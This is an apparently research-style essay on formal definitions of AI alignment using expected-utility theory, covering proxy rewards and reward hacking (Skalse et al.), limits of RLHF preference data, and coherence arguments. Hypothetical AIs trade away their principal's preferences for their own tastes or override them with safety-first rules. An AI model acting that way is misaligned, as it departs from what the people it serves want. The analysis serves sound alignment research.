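Suppose H is buying a car and doesn't mind whether it is red or blue. There is also a better model, which H would prefer to either. H's utilities are 0.5 for red, 0.5 for blue and 1 for the better model, which we can call good. A is handling the purchase and has a slight preference for red:

| | red | blue | good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u (H) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
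| v (A) | 0.51 | 0.5 | 1 |

A never contradicts H's ranking of the three outcomes themselves. Both rank good first, and they differ only in that A prefers red to blue while H is indifferent between them.

Now one dealer offers the red car for sure, and another offers a 99% chance of the blue car and a 1% chance of the better model. H's expected utility is 0.5 from the first dealer and 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505 from the second, so H prefers the second. A's expected utility is 0.51 from the first and 0.505 from the second, so A buys the red car. A has reversed one of H's strict preferences, although it seemed to differ from H only in having an opinion about color, which H doesn't care about.

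For any lottery over the three outcomes, A's expected utility is

0.5 + 0.5 × (chance of good) + 0.01 × (chance of red).

So A will give up one percentage point of the chance of good for fifty percentage points of the chance of red. H wouldn't give up any. A will give up at most a 2% chance of good to get the red car for sure instead of the blue one. If A's preference for red were a hundred times weaker, with v(red) = 0.5001, it would give up at most 0.02%, which is small but still more than H would give up.

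In a triangle with red, blue and good at its corners, H's indifference lines run parallel to the side joining red and blue, and A's are tilted slightly. A's line through red meets the opposite side at 98% blue and 2% good. Between this line and the side joining red and blue is a thin triangle of lotteries that H prefers to the red car and A doesn't. It makes up 2% of the whole triangle's area. Weakening A's preference between red and blue makes this region thinner, but it disappears only if A has no preference between them.

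A can still have a habit of choosing red. If the only options are red and blue, A has to choose one, and H won't mind if it chooses red every time. The habit matters only if A would give something up to choose red. The post on CEV similarly concedes that there is no harm in the AI leaning one way where nobody cares, provided the lean doesn't enter its utility function.

One commenter on the post objects that the possibility of a bad choice isn't decisive, and that we should also ask how likely it is and how much H would lose. The objection is fair, and in the car example the loss is small, at most 0.01 in expected utility. But such choices aren't rare, because two plans that H regards as equally good in every other respect will usually differ at least slightly in their chances of success. Most of the choices in which A's taste for red makes a difference will therefore be near-ties, where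 H does have a preference, rather than exact ties.

One participant in the same discussion considers adding a rule that the AI always takes an option that is best for everyone. The participant grants that this would be an improvement, but points out that the AI would no longer satisfy the vNM axioms. With one principal, the rule would make A follow H whenever H has a strict preference and use its own tastes only to break exact ties, so A would again violate continuity.

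### Can an aligned AI have preferences of its own?

The example bears on an attempt to define AI alignment formally. The idea behind the definition is that an AI will probably have preferences about things that don't matter to people, such as details of its own implementation that make no difference to how it behaves. Requiring it to have exactly the same utility function as its principal would therefore be too strict. Instead, the definition is supposed to capture three rules:

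- If H prefers x to y, A prefers x to y.
- If H has no preference between x and y, A may prefer either.
- If H prefers y to x, A does not prefer x to y.

The first rule is the strict-preference condition, and the third follows from it. The second rule gives A its freedom. However, the formal version, Statement 1, calls A aligned with H if, for all choices x and y,

u(x) ≤ u(y) implies v(x) ≤ v(y).

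This is the weak-preference condition, and it differs from the three rules in two ways. First, it removes the freedom in the second rule. If u(x) = u(y), the formula applies in both directions and gives v(x) = v(y), so A must be indifferent whenever H is. This excludes the AI that likes red cars, which the rules were meant to allow. Second, it doesn't enforce the first rule. An AI that wants nothing has a constant v, which satisfies the condition even though the AI doesn't prefer x to y when H does. The rules were meant to exclude such an AI.

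Replacing both ≤ signs with < gives the first rule exactly. If the choices are only red, blue and good, this works as intended, and A may prefer red. But if the choices include lotteries, the mixing argument applies and A must be indifferent between red and blue. So if an AI maximises expected utility, following the first rule excludes every preference the second rule would permit. A better formula would not fix this, because the problem is in the idea itself.

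The same problem arises if A's preference concerns only its own implementation. Suppose red and blue are two ways of running the AI that are equally good for H. If A prefers red by the same margin as before, it will turn down an extra 1% chance of a good result for H in order to be run that way. The preference therefore changes A's choices, even if the two implementations behave identically.

Statement 2 replaces the utility functions with preference orderings, because a utility function often can't represent people's preferences. A is now aligned if it finds y at least as good as x whenever H does. If H is indifferent between x and y, A must still be indifferent. But orderings can be incomplete, and if H can't compare x and y, the condition leaves A free to prefer either. Statement 1 doesn't allow this freedom, because any two numbers can be compared.

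### A deference condition in Lean

Li defines an AI with aligned preferences in the Lean code that accompanies the proof of the vNM theorem. The AI must satisfy the vNM axioms and what Li calls the deference principle. Li explains that if humans prefer L to every lottery N that they prefer M to, then the AI should prefer L to M. In the code, the AI only has to find L at least as good as M.

For a principal with complete and transitive preferences, this is equivalent to the weak-preference condition, because the "if" part holds exactly when H finds L at least as good as M. To see this, read "prefer" as "find at least as good" for H too. H finds M at least as good as itself, so taking N to be M, the "if" part requires H to find L at least as good as M. Conversely, if H finds L at least as good as M, then by transitivity H finds L at least as good as anything that M is at least as good as. The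 equivalence also holds if "prefer" means strict preference for H. So Li's explanation gives a ≥ 0, and it counts an AI that is indifferent between all options as deferring to humans.

The code swaps the two lotteries. Its condition is that if humans prefer M to N whenever they prefer L to N, then the AI finds L at least as good as M. By the same reasoning, this requires A to find L at least as good as M whenever H finds M at least as good as L. A must then be indifferent wherever H is, so v = a·u + b. Since v(worst) must be at least v(best), a is at most zero. An AI that satisfies the code's definition is therefore either indifferent between all lotteries or ranks them in the reverse of its principal's order.

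Lean did not detect this because the deference principle is part of a definition, and Lean can check that a proof follows from its definitions but not that a definition expresses what its author meant. Swapping L and M in the code would make it match Li's explanation. To also exclude the AI that wants nothing, the code would have to require A to have a strict preference whenever H has one.

The safety constraint in the same definition has a similar problem with weak and strict preference. It requires that for any lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery that the AI finds at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so every AI satisfies the constraint. If the constraint required a strictly better lottery, it would exclude any AI that counts a catastrophe among its best outcomes, but it would still allow one that ranks a catastrophe second-best.

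## Which comparisons the agreement must cover

The conditions so far apply to every pair of lotteries, but nobody can check an AI on all of them. People who train or test an AI mostly compare two definite things, such as two answers to the same question. How much of the theorem still holds if A agrees with H about only some pairs?

### Agreement on sure outcomes

A and H can rank the outcomes alike and still disagree about gambles, as the squared utilities showed. Let H's utilities for bad, middling and good again be 0, 0.5 and 1, and let A's be 0, 0.9 and 1. Suppose the choice is between middling for sure and a gamble with an 80% chance of good and a 20% chance of bad. The gamble's expected utility is 0.8 for both of them. H takes the gamble, because 0.8 is more than 0.5, and A takes middling, because 0.9 is more than 0.8. They disagree in the same way whenever the chance of good is between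 50% and 90%.

Agreement on the order of the outcomes does settle some choices between lotteries. To see which, write expected utility as a sum of steps:

u(L) = u(bad) + [u(middling) − u(bad)] × (chance of middling or better) + [u(good) − u(middling)] × (chance of good)

From the order of the outcomes, we know only that both steps are positive. So if L has at least as high a chance as M of a middling or better outcome, and at least as high a chance of a good one, then H and A both find L at least as good as M. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. For any other pair, how H and A rank the two depends on the sizes of the steps, which are 0.5 and 0.5 for H but 0.9 and 0.1 for A. Adding more outcomes doesn't help, because each one adds another step of unknown size.

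Preferences between lotteries reveal the sizes of utility differences, which no list of preferences between sure outcomes can express. Bowling and colleagues show how to state a claim about utility differences purely as a preference. With three outcomes, "middling beats bad by k times as much as good beats middling" means the same as "middling is exactly as good as a gamble with a k/(1+k) chance of good and otherwise bad". For H, k is 1 and the chance is 50%. For A, k is 9 and the chance is 90%.

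### A small region of lotteries

Although agreement on all sure outcomes is not enough, agreement on a tiny set of lotteries can be. The set needs to have full dimension, meaning it contains some lottery C and every lottery whose probabilities are close enough to C's. With three outcomes, a small disc anywhere inside the triangle of lotteries is enough.

The proof shrinks any comparison until it fits inside the region. Take any two lotteries L and M, and mix a small share t of each into C:

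L′ = (1−t)C + tL

M′ = (1−t)C + tM

If t is small enough, L′ and M′ are both in the region. By independence, H and A each rank L′ and M′ the same way they rank L and M, so if they disagreed about L and M, they would also disagree about L′ and M′. Agreement inside the region therefore extends to all lotteries, and v = a·u + b with a > 0, as long as H isn't indifferent to everything. The same argument works for the one-directional conditions. For example, if A never reverses one of H's strict preferences within the region, it never does so anywhere.

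To see the shrinking at work, suppose that we test A only on lotteries that give each outcome a probability within one percentage point of a third. Let C be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and t be 0.01. The choice between middling and the 80% gamble becomes:

| Lottery | bad | middling | good | H's expected utility | A's expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L′, from middling for sure | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.330 | 0.500 | 0.636 |
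| M′, from the 80% gamble | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.338 | 0.503 | 0.635 |

H still prefers the second lottery and A the first, so the test detects the disagreement, but A's margin has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.001. A smaller region contains the same information in principle, but a tester has to detect smaller differences.

### What a region can leave out

If no lottery in the region gives a particular outcome positive probability, the region doesn't have full dimension, and agreement there doesn't constrain A's utility for that outcome.

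Suppose there is a fourth outcome, disaster, with a utility of −100 for H and 5 for A, and that A's other utilities are the same as H's. The two agree on every lottery over bad, middling and good, but they disagree about a gamble with a 99% chance of good and a 1% chance of disaster. H's expected utility is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so H would rather have bad for sure. A's is 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04, so A prefers the gamble even to good for sure. No number of tests without a chance of disaster would reveal this disagreement, and a tester has an obvious reason to leave disaster out.

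Agreement constrains A's utility for disaster only if the probability of disaster varies among the lotteries compared. If every lottery in the region has exactly a 1% chance of disaster, A's utility for disaster adds the same amount to each and affects no comparison. Similarly, if red and blue are equally likely in every lottery, agreement constrains only the average of A's utilities for the two. In general, agreement constrains v only in the directions in which the probabilities vary.

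### From lotteries to policies

Reinforcement learning has a close counterpart to this. A system moves through states, choosing an action in each and receiving a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy's value is the total reward we expect from it, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ per step.

We can calculate this value from the policy's visit counts. The visit count of a state and action is the number of times we expect the policy to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted in the same way. The value is the sum of each visit count times the reward for that state and action. The visit counts add up to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying them by 1−γ gives a lottery over pairs of states and actions, with the rewards as utilities.

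A policy can't produce every lottery over state-action pairs, because the environment determines which states follow which. With S states and K actions, these lotteries can vary in SK − 1 directions, but the visit counts of policies vary in only S(K − 1), which is S − 1 fewer. So two rewards can rank all policies identically without one being a positive affine transform of the other. For instance, a designer could add a bonus for entering each state and subtract an equal amount for leaving it, discounted so that the two cancel along any path. This leaves only a term that depends on the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

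In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a designer can safely train a system on a proxy for the reward the designer cares about. They call two rewards unhackable if the pair meets the no-reversal condition on a chosen set of policies, and hackable otherwise.

### The cleaning robot

In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, written [1, 1, 1]. The designer asks only for the attic and the bedroom, so the proxy reward is [1, 1, 0].

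If the robot picks a set of rooms and cleans them, this omission is harmless. When the proxy ranks one set strictly above another, the first set includes at least one more of the attic and bedroom than the second does. The second can make up at most one room by including the kitchen, so its true reward is never higher. The two rewards are therefore unhackable over the eight sets of rooms.

Leaving out the bedroom as well makes the proxy [1, 0, 0], which is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (true reward 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true reward 2). Skalse and colleagues also consider a proxy that ignores differences between rooms, [1, 1, 1]. It is unhackable when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2]. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true reward 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

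Now return to the safe proxy, [1, 1, 0], and let the robot randomise. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean the attic for sure | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen, and the attic with a 90% chance | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy ranks the first policy higher, but the second is better. Without randomising, the proxy was safe only because its smallest difference was a whole room, which was enough to outweigh the kitchen. Randomising allows differences as small as we like, including ones too small to outweigh the kitchen. In the car example, A likewise gave up a small chance of the better model for the sake of a colour.

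If the world is uncertain, even a robot that never randomises is choosing between lotteries. Suppose it cleans the kitchen first and its battery has a 10% chance of dying before it gets to the attic. Then "clean the kitchen, then the attic" is a deterministic policy with exactly the rewards in the second row.

### Why safe proxies are so rare

The main result of Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 1, generalises this failure. A reward is trivial if it gives all the policies under consideration the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank those policies identically. If the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own, then any two non-trivial rewards that form an unhackable pair on the set are equivalent on it.

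The proof is short if policies may depend on what has happened so far, because the system can then flip a coin at the start and follow one of two policies from then on. Let R₁ and R₂ be unhackable and non-trivial.

1. Some policy is best under both rewards. To find it, take the policies that are best under R₁ and choose the one among them with the highest value under R₂. If another policy had a higher value still under R₂, it would have to be worse under R₁, and that would be a reversal. In the same way, some policy is worst under both.
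2. For any policy π, there is a chance α such that, under R₁, π is exactly as good as following the best policy with probability α and the worst otherwise. Let β be the corresponding chance under R₂.
3. Suppose α is less than β, and consider the mixture that follows the best policy with a probability halfway between them. This mixture is better than π under R₁ and worse than π under R₂, which is a reversal. The same happens the other way round if α is greater than β. So α = β.

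Each policy therefore falls at the same point on the scale from worst to best under both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies alike. This argument is the calibration proof with the no-reversal condition in place of indifference.

The coin flip isn't available for policies that depend only on the current state. In a hallway, such a policy can flip a new coin at every step, but that is very different from flipping once and then always going left or always going right. Skalse and colleagues instead work with visit counts, showing that an open set of policies produces a region with full dimension among the visit counts that policies can reach. They can then shrink any comparison into that region, much as we did with lotteries.

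Corollary 2 shows that the theorem still applies when a designer considers only certain kinds of policies that training is likely to produce. It covers policies whose value is within some small amount of the best, and nearly deterministic policies, which in every state take some action with at least a given probability below one. Both sets contain open sets, so a non-trivial unhackable proxy must still rank the policies in either set exactly as the true reward does.

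Skalse and colleagues also define a simplification, a proxy that may turn strict preferences into ties but must keep every existing tie and never reverse a preference. This is the weak-preference condition plus the requirement that at least one strict preference becomes a tie. On a set of policies that contains an open set, the only simplification is the trivial one. The robot's proxy [1, 1, 0] isn't a simplification even over the eight sets of rooms, because it breaks the tie between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen.

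These definitions are strict, because a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never reach either one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the definition may be too strict. In their example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn a low proxy reward and a very high true one, but it is unlikely to do so by accident. Improving a hackable proxy's reward could therefore make things worse, but it won't necessarily do so.

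### Finite sets of policies

If the set of policies is finite, every reward has a non-trivial unhackable partner that isn't equivalent to it (Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues). The proof gradually turns the reward R₁ into −R₁ while avoiding trivial rewards. There are only finitely many strict preferences to reverse, and each has to become a tie before it reverses. The reward at the first tie therefore differs from R₁ but hasn't reversed any of its preferences. But if the policies are numerous and closely spaced, the first tie can come almost immediately, and the partner found this way is then almost the same as R₁.

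The original statement requires only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this is too weak, because the theorem fails if all the visit counts lie on one line. The simplest case is a set of two policies. If R₁ ranks one above the other, any other reward ranks them the same way, reverses them or is trivial, so R₁ has no partner of the required kind. Two outcomes were too few in the theory of lotteries for the same reason. In the proof, every path from R₁ to −R₁ passes through a trivial reward when the visit counts lie on one line. The corrected theorem therefore requires visit counts that are not all on one line. This condition is easy to satisfy and leaves the rest of the argument unchanged.

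Even a finite set of policies can be restrictive. Skalse and colleagues study an environment with two states and two actions, which gives four deterministic policies. Four policies can be strictly ordered in 24 ways, but only 12 of those orders come from any reward. A reward that gives three of the policies the same value must also give it to the fourth. We'd expect this from the count of directions, because the visit counts here lie in a plane and three points that aren't on a line determine a plane.

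### When the model of the world is wrong

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the main theorem to systems that have the right reward but the wrong model of their environment. A world model gives the probability of each next state after each action. Two world models are exploitable if, with the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every pair of non-trivial world models is exploitable unless the two rank all the policies identically. As with rewards, considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem.

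The earlier proof doesn't work here because a policy's value isn't linear in the world model's probabilities, since an error about one step also changes where the system is at every later step. The new proof uses small changes to a policy instead. If some small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two models must rank all policies the same way. The same argument works for a change of reward, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* recovers Theorem 1 as a special case.

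A finite set of policies, however, no longer guarantees a pair of world models that is unexploitable without being equivalent. The counterexample has two states, each with one action that earns a reward of 1 and one that earns nothing. The first policy always takes the rewarded action, the second never does, and the third does so in only one of the states. The system is equally likely to start in either state, so the third policy ranks between the other two under every world model. All world models are therefore equivalent on this set, and no such pair exists.

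### What preference training can learn from comparisons

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the language model to score well on that reward. If each response counts as a sure outcome and people choose without error, the comparisons reveal how they rank the responses but not how much better they consider one than another.

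The missing information matters even when nobody is gambling in the ordinary sense. A developer who releases a language model doesn't know which prompts it will receive, so the model amounts to a lottery over prompts and responses. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) study a single developer whose preferences over such models satisfy the vNM axioms. They prove that no training algorithm can always find the developer's favourite among the available models using only ordinal comparisons, which record that one response is better than another but not by how much.

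The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers can agree about which response is better on every prompt but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that relies on those comparisons picks the same model for both developers, and it is the wrong model for one of them. In an example with three prompts, one model avoids a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100, and the other makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model is better on two of the three prompts, although its improvements are worth only 0.4 in total.

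Suppose the person could also compare lotteries over responses, but still only within one prompt at a time. The one-person theorem would then apply to each prompt separately, giving v = a·u + b with a different a and b for each. The language model has no influence over which prompts arrive, so the differences in b are harmless. The differences in a matter because they determine how much an improvement on one prompt counts against an improvement on another. To set the values of a, someone has to make comparisons that involve more than one prompt.

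In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) describe training as learning which of a model's existing skills to apply to which query, when the model can't tell all queries apart. In the worst case, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the best achievable utility is higher than what training achieves by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. A particular training run may do much better. The loss typically comes from passing over a compromise strategy, one that does fairly well on every query but is rarely the best on any. Checking and correcting one's own work is an example, since it looks like wasted effort whenever the first attempt was right. A few direct measurements of utility can greatly limit the loss. For choosing among m strategies, a number of measurements proportional to the square of log m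 is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor.

Whitfill and Slocum collected such measurements by asking people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 answers and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In one experiment, labelers also said directly which of two models, differing on three prompts, they preferred overall. Training on willingness to pay selected the preferred model in 90% of cases, while training on comparisons alone did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

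This is good evidence that strength of preference contains useful information, but money isn't automatically a vNM scale. Someone who would pay $10 for one improvement and $5 for another might not be indifferent between getting the second for sure and having a 50% chance of the first. They would be indifferent only if their utility were linear in money, which Whitfill and Slocum assume. That assumption is reasonable for a few dollars, but much less so for an improvement that prevents a medical disaster.

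### Reading strength from inconsistency

People don't choose without error, and standard RLHF puts their inconsistency to use. The usual statistical model, called Bradley–Terry, gives the probability that a person picks x over y as

1 / (1 + e^−[r(x) − r(y)])

where r is the reward to be learned. The difference r(x) − r(y) is therefore the logarithm of the odds of picking x. As *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, RLHF can in this way pick up the strength of preferences from labels that are mainly ordinal, because a larger difference in utility makes the choice more predictable.

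Differences in the reward r are meaningful, but they need not match differences in H's vNM utility. Suppose H picks middling over bad 90% of the time and good over middling 60% of the time. The log odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so if r(bad) is 0, r(middling) is 2.20 and r(good) is about 2.60. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this gives middling a reward of 0.84. H's vNM utility for middling could still be 0.5 on the same scale, because r measures how easily H tells the outcomes apart rather than what risks H will take. An AI that maximised this reward would then choose middling over a 70% chance of good and a 30% chance of bad, although H would prefer the gamble.

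More comparisons of sure outcomes won't reveal the problem. The fitted rewards predict that H will pick good over bad about 93% of the time, and that may be exactly right. But r matches u only if how predictably H chooses between two outcomes depends on their vNM utility difference in the same way for every pair, and comparisons of sure outcomes can't test this.

There are good reasons to doubt it. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people nearly always pick a response without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Bradley–Terry then treats the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the reward model has to infer how often people would choose each response from other pairs.

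Zhao and colleagues add that we would need to know the form of the noise in advance. In another version of Bradley–Terry, the chance of picking x over y is u(x) / [u(x) + u(y)]. If people choose x 75% of the time, the usual version implies that the utilities differ by about 1.1, while this ratio version implies that x has three times the utility of y. Multiplying all the utilities for one query by 100 leaves every probability in the ratio version unchanged, so the frequencies carry no information about how much that query matters. Zhao and colleagues prove that training under this kind of noise can still fall far short of the best achievable result.

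Attention causes a further problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, observes that people can be split nearly evenly between two responses either because the responses are about equally good or because the difference between them is hard to notice. In Xing's model, the log odds are the true difference in reward multiplied by the person's attention to that pair, plus any default leaning towards one option. If attention can vary from pair to pair, then even without default leanings, any utilities that put the outcomes in the right order fit the choice frequencies perfectly, so we can infer only the order from them. In our example, H's utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 fit if attention is 4.4 for middling against bad and 0.8 for good against middling. A's utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 also fit if attention is 2.4 and 4.1 respectively.

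Fitting Bradley–Terry to such data can even get the order wrong. Suppose the best of three responses beats each of the others 60% of the time, because its advantages are hard to see, while the second-best beats the worst 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair. But if each pair is equally common in the data, the fitted reward is higher for the second-best response than for the best, because the second-best beats the worst so often. Xing also finds that votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, contain cycles larger than chance would explain. No single reward can reproduce such cycles. Uneven attention could produce them, but so could differences between the voters.

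### Asking about gambles

A more direct remedy is to measure u(middling) as the vNM theorem does, with gambles between good and bad. If H's errors are equally likely to favour either option, H will choose middling over the gamble half the time when the chance of good equals u(middling). This is true however consistent H is elsewhere and however little attention H pays, as long as H pays some. But a general leaning towards sure things would shift the estimate.

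Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, develop a full statistical method along these lines for choices about money. They assume that a person chooses by expected utility plus a random error, and they estimate the utility function and the size of the error together. They also assume that the person prefers more money to less and dislikes risk, which helps the method work with fewer answers. They prove that the estimate approaches the true utility function as the number of answers grows, if the lotteries in the questions meet certain conditions.

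Errors in such choices are common. People who face the same risky choice twice make the same decision only about 75–85% of the time, according to research that Chen and Liu cite. Chen and Liu tested their method on a simulated investor whose errors followed the assumed pattern, so it is not yet known how well the method works with real people, or with outcomes harder to describe than sums of money.

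## Which axioms the AI itself must satisfy

The results so far assumed that A satisfies all four vNM axioms, which is a strong assumption about a machine. Here we drop A's axioms one at a time, while H remains an expected-utility maximiser who isn't indifferent to everything. The theorem needs all of A's axioms except continuity when the indifference condition links A to H, but only continuity when the strict-preference condition does.

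### An AI that only breaks ties

Suppose A ranks lotteries by H's expected utility and, when two are tied, prefers the one with the higher chance of a red car. A prefers the red car to the blue one, but it would give up the red car for a blue one plus a one-in-a-million chance of the better model. It meets the strict-preference condition because H's utility always comes first. Its ranking is complete and transitive because it compares lotteries on one number and uses a second only to break ties, much as alphabetical order uses the second letter only when the first letters match. It also satisfies independence, because mixing the same third lottery into L and M shrinks their difference in expected utility and their difference in the chance of red by the same factor.

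Only continuity fails. A ranks the better model first, then red, then blue, so continuity requires some gamble between the better model and blue to be exactly as good as red. But any chance of the better model makes the gamble better than red, and with no chance of it the gamble is just the blue car, which is worse than red.

Rankings like this are called lexicographic, and the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that they are the only alternative to ordinary expected utility when the continuity axiom is dropped. According to his theorem, as stated in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), a ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when each outcome can be given a list of utilities so that lotteries are compared by their expected value on the first entry, then on the second if the first is tied, and so on.

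After deleting any constant entries from A's list, let v₁ be the first remaining entry. If H strictly prefers L to M, so does A, so v₁ can't be lower for L than for M. By the no-reversal result, v₁ = a·u + b with a > 0. So even without continuity, A must put H's utility first and is free only in how it breaks ties.

That freedom seldom matters, because two real plans are rarely tied exactly for H, as the car example suggested. Most exact ties are built in by someone. Shakerinava and colleagues describe an agent that has four steps to move around a small map and ranks plans by safety first and reward second. From one starting point, it passes up a high reward for a safer route. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes for the reward. The tie exists because every risky move carries exactly a 10% chance of harm. If moves in one direction carried a 10.00001% chance instead,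 the reward would no longer affect the agent's choice.

Some algorithms give the lower priorities more influence by allowing slack in the higher ones, but this violates the strict-preference condition. Suppose A follows H's preferences only when expected utilities differ by more than 0.01, and otherwise follows its own taste. If three lotteries are worth 0.500, 0.508 and 0.516 to H, A's preferences might be cyclic. It could prefer the first to the second and the second to the third because of their colours, but the third to the first because their utilities differ by 0.016.

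Proposals in AI safety often give something priority over the principal's overall utility. Under the "Safety First" axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues, any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. An AI that follows it will reverse some of H's strict preferences. If disaster has a utility of −100, H prefers a gamble between the good outcome and disaster to a certain middling outcome whenever the chance of disaster is below about 0.5%, but A refuses the gamble at any chance above zero. They could agree only if H also gave safety absolute priority, and then H would violate continuity too.

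### AIs that respect every indifference

Without independence, the indifference condition allows A to prefer that H's expected utility be as close as possible to 0.5. Two lotteries that are equally good for H are equally far from 0.5, so A is indifferent between them too. A's ranking is also complete, transitive and continuous. But A prefers middling to good, and would rather H get a coin flip between good and bad than good for sure.

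When A satisfied all four axioms, its ranking had to be H's, the reverse of H's or total indifference. This ranking is none of these, and it violates independence. A is indifferent between good and bad, so independence requires it to remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with good. But mixing good with good gives good for sure, which A ranks last, while mixing bad with good gives the coin flip, which A ranks first.

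Any rule that depends only on H's expected utility meets the indifference condition, but independence restricts how the rule can use that number. By the indifference condition, A finds each lottery exactly as good as a gamble between H's best and worst outcomes with the same expected utility for H. By transitivity, A's ranking of those gambles therefore determines its ranking of all lotteries. If A prefers H's best outcome to the worst, independence makes it prefer gambles with a higher chance of the best. If A prefers the worst, it prefers gambles with a lower chance of the best, and if it is indifferent between the two outcomes, it is indifferent between all the gambles. This argument doesn't use continuity. McCarthy and colleagues find that Harsanyi's conclusion for groups also survives almost unchanged without continuity, provided that utilities can be lists of numbers.

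Their version also drops completeness. With one principal, this adds a fourth possibility, which is that A cannot compare H's best and worst outcomes. Independence then prevents A from comparing any two lotteries that H doesn't find equally good.

Dropping transitivity instead allows cycles. For the outcomes bad, middling and good, suppose A compares two lotteries by how much they differ in the chance of middling and in H's expected utility. A agrees with H if the first difference is larger, and reverses H's preference if the second is larger. If the differences are equal, or if H is indifferent, A is indifferent. This rule satisfies the other three axioms, but A prefers good to middling, middling to bad, and bad to good.

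Independence is also needed under the weak-preference and no-reversal conditions. For example, an AI might try to raise H's expected utility to 0.5 and not care about any improvement beyond that. It never prefers what is worse for H, and it isn't indifferent to everything, so if it satisfied all four axioms, it would have to share H's preferences. But it is indifferent between middling and good, while H prefers good. The AI violates independence because it is no longer indifferent when each outcome is mixed half and half with bad. The mixture with middling gives H an expected utility of 0.25 and the mixture with good gives 0.5, so the AI prefers the second. This AI is less contrived than the others, because a designer might well want a system that stops when the result is good enough.

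### Why continuity is enough

Under the strict-preference condition, none of these AIs is possible, and we can drop completeness, transitivity and independence all at once. The proof needs a form of continuity that doesn't rely on the other axioms:

*Continuity along mixtures* requires that if A finds (1−ε)L + εN at least as good as M for every small positive ε, then A finds L at least as good as M. The same conclusion must hold if N is mixed into M instead of L.

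In other words, a judgment that holds for every small share of N must not disappear when the share reaches zero.

If H strictly prefers one lottery to another, A does too, by the strict-preference condition. The remaining case is a pair of lotteries, L and M, between which H is indifferent.

1. If L is not already as good as H's best outcome, mix a share ε of that outcome into L. H strictly prefers the result to M, so A does too, for every positive ε. By continuity along mixtures, A finds L at least as good as M.
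2. If L is as good as H's best outcome, so is M. In that case mix a share ε of H's worst outcome into M. H strictly prefers L to the result, so A does too, and again A finds L at least as good as M.
3. The same steps with L and M exchanged show that A finds M at least as good as L. So A is indifferent between them.

H's preferences are complete, so every pair of lotteries is now covered, and A ranks each one exactly as H does. The proof never assumed that A could compare all lotteries, or that its preferences were transitive or satisfied independence. A has these properties because H has them. (This is the earlier mixing argument with most of its assumptions about A removed.)

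The original continuity axiom also suffices if A is complete. It requires that when one lottery ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is equally good. Without completeness, A could satisfy this axiom and agree with H on every other pair, but not rank red against blue at all.

The theorem therefore doesn't need a prior argument that AIs maximise expected utility. Someone who doubts that machines will satisfy independence can still accept the theorem, because the independence comes from H's preferences. But one must still show that a given AI shares H's strict preferences, which is much harder than showing that it satisfies continuity.

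### Must capable agents maximise expected utility?

Much of the writing on AI alignment has assumed that advanced systems will act as if they maximise expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this view to "coherence arguments" by Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, who hold that an agent that violates the axioms can be exploited. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the most extensive version. He argues for completeness with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with a sure loss, and then uses completeness to argue for the other three axioms. A forum post, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, adds that the pressure towards the axioms seems to grow with capability, so a system well beyond human level should come closer to satisfying them than people do. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026)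 cites research that has already constructed money pumps against language models with intransitive preferences.

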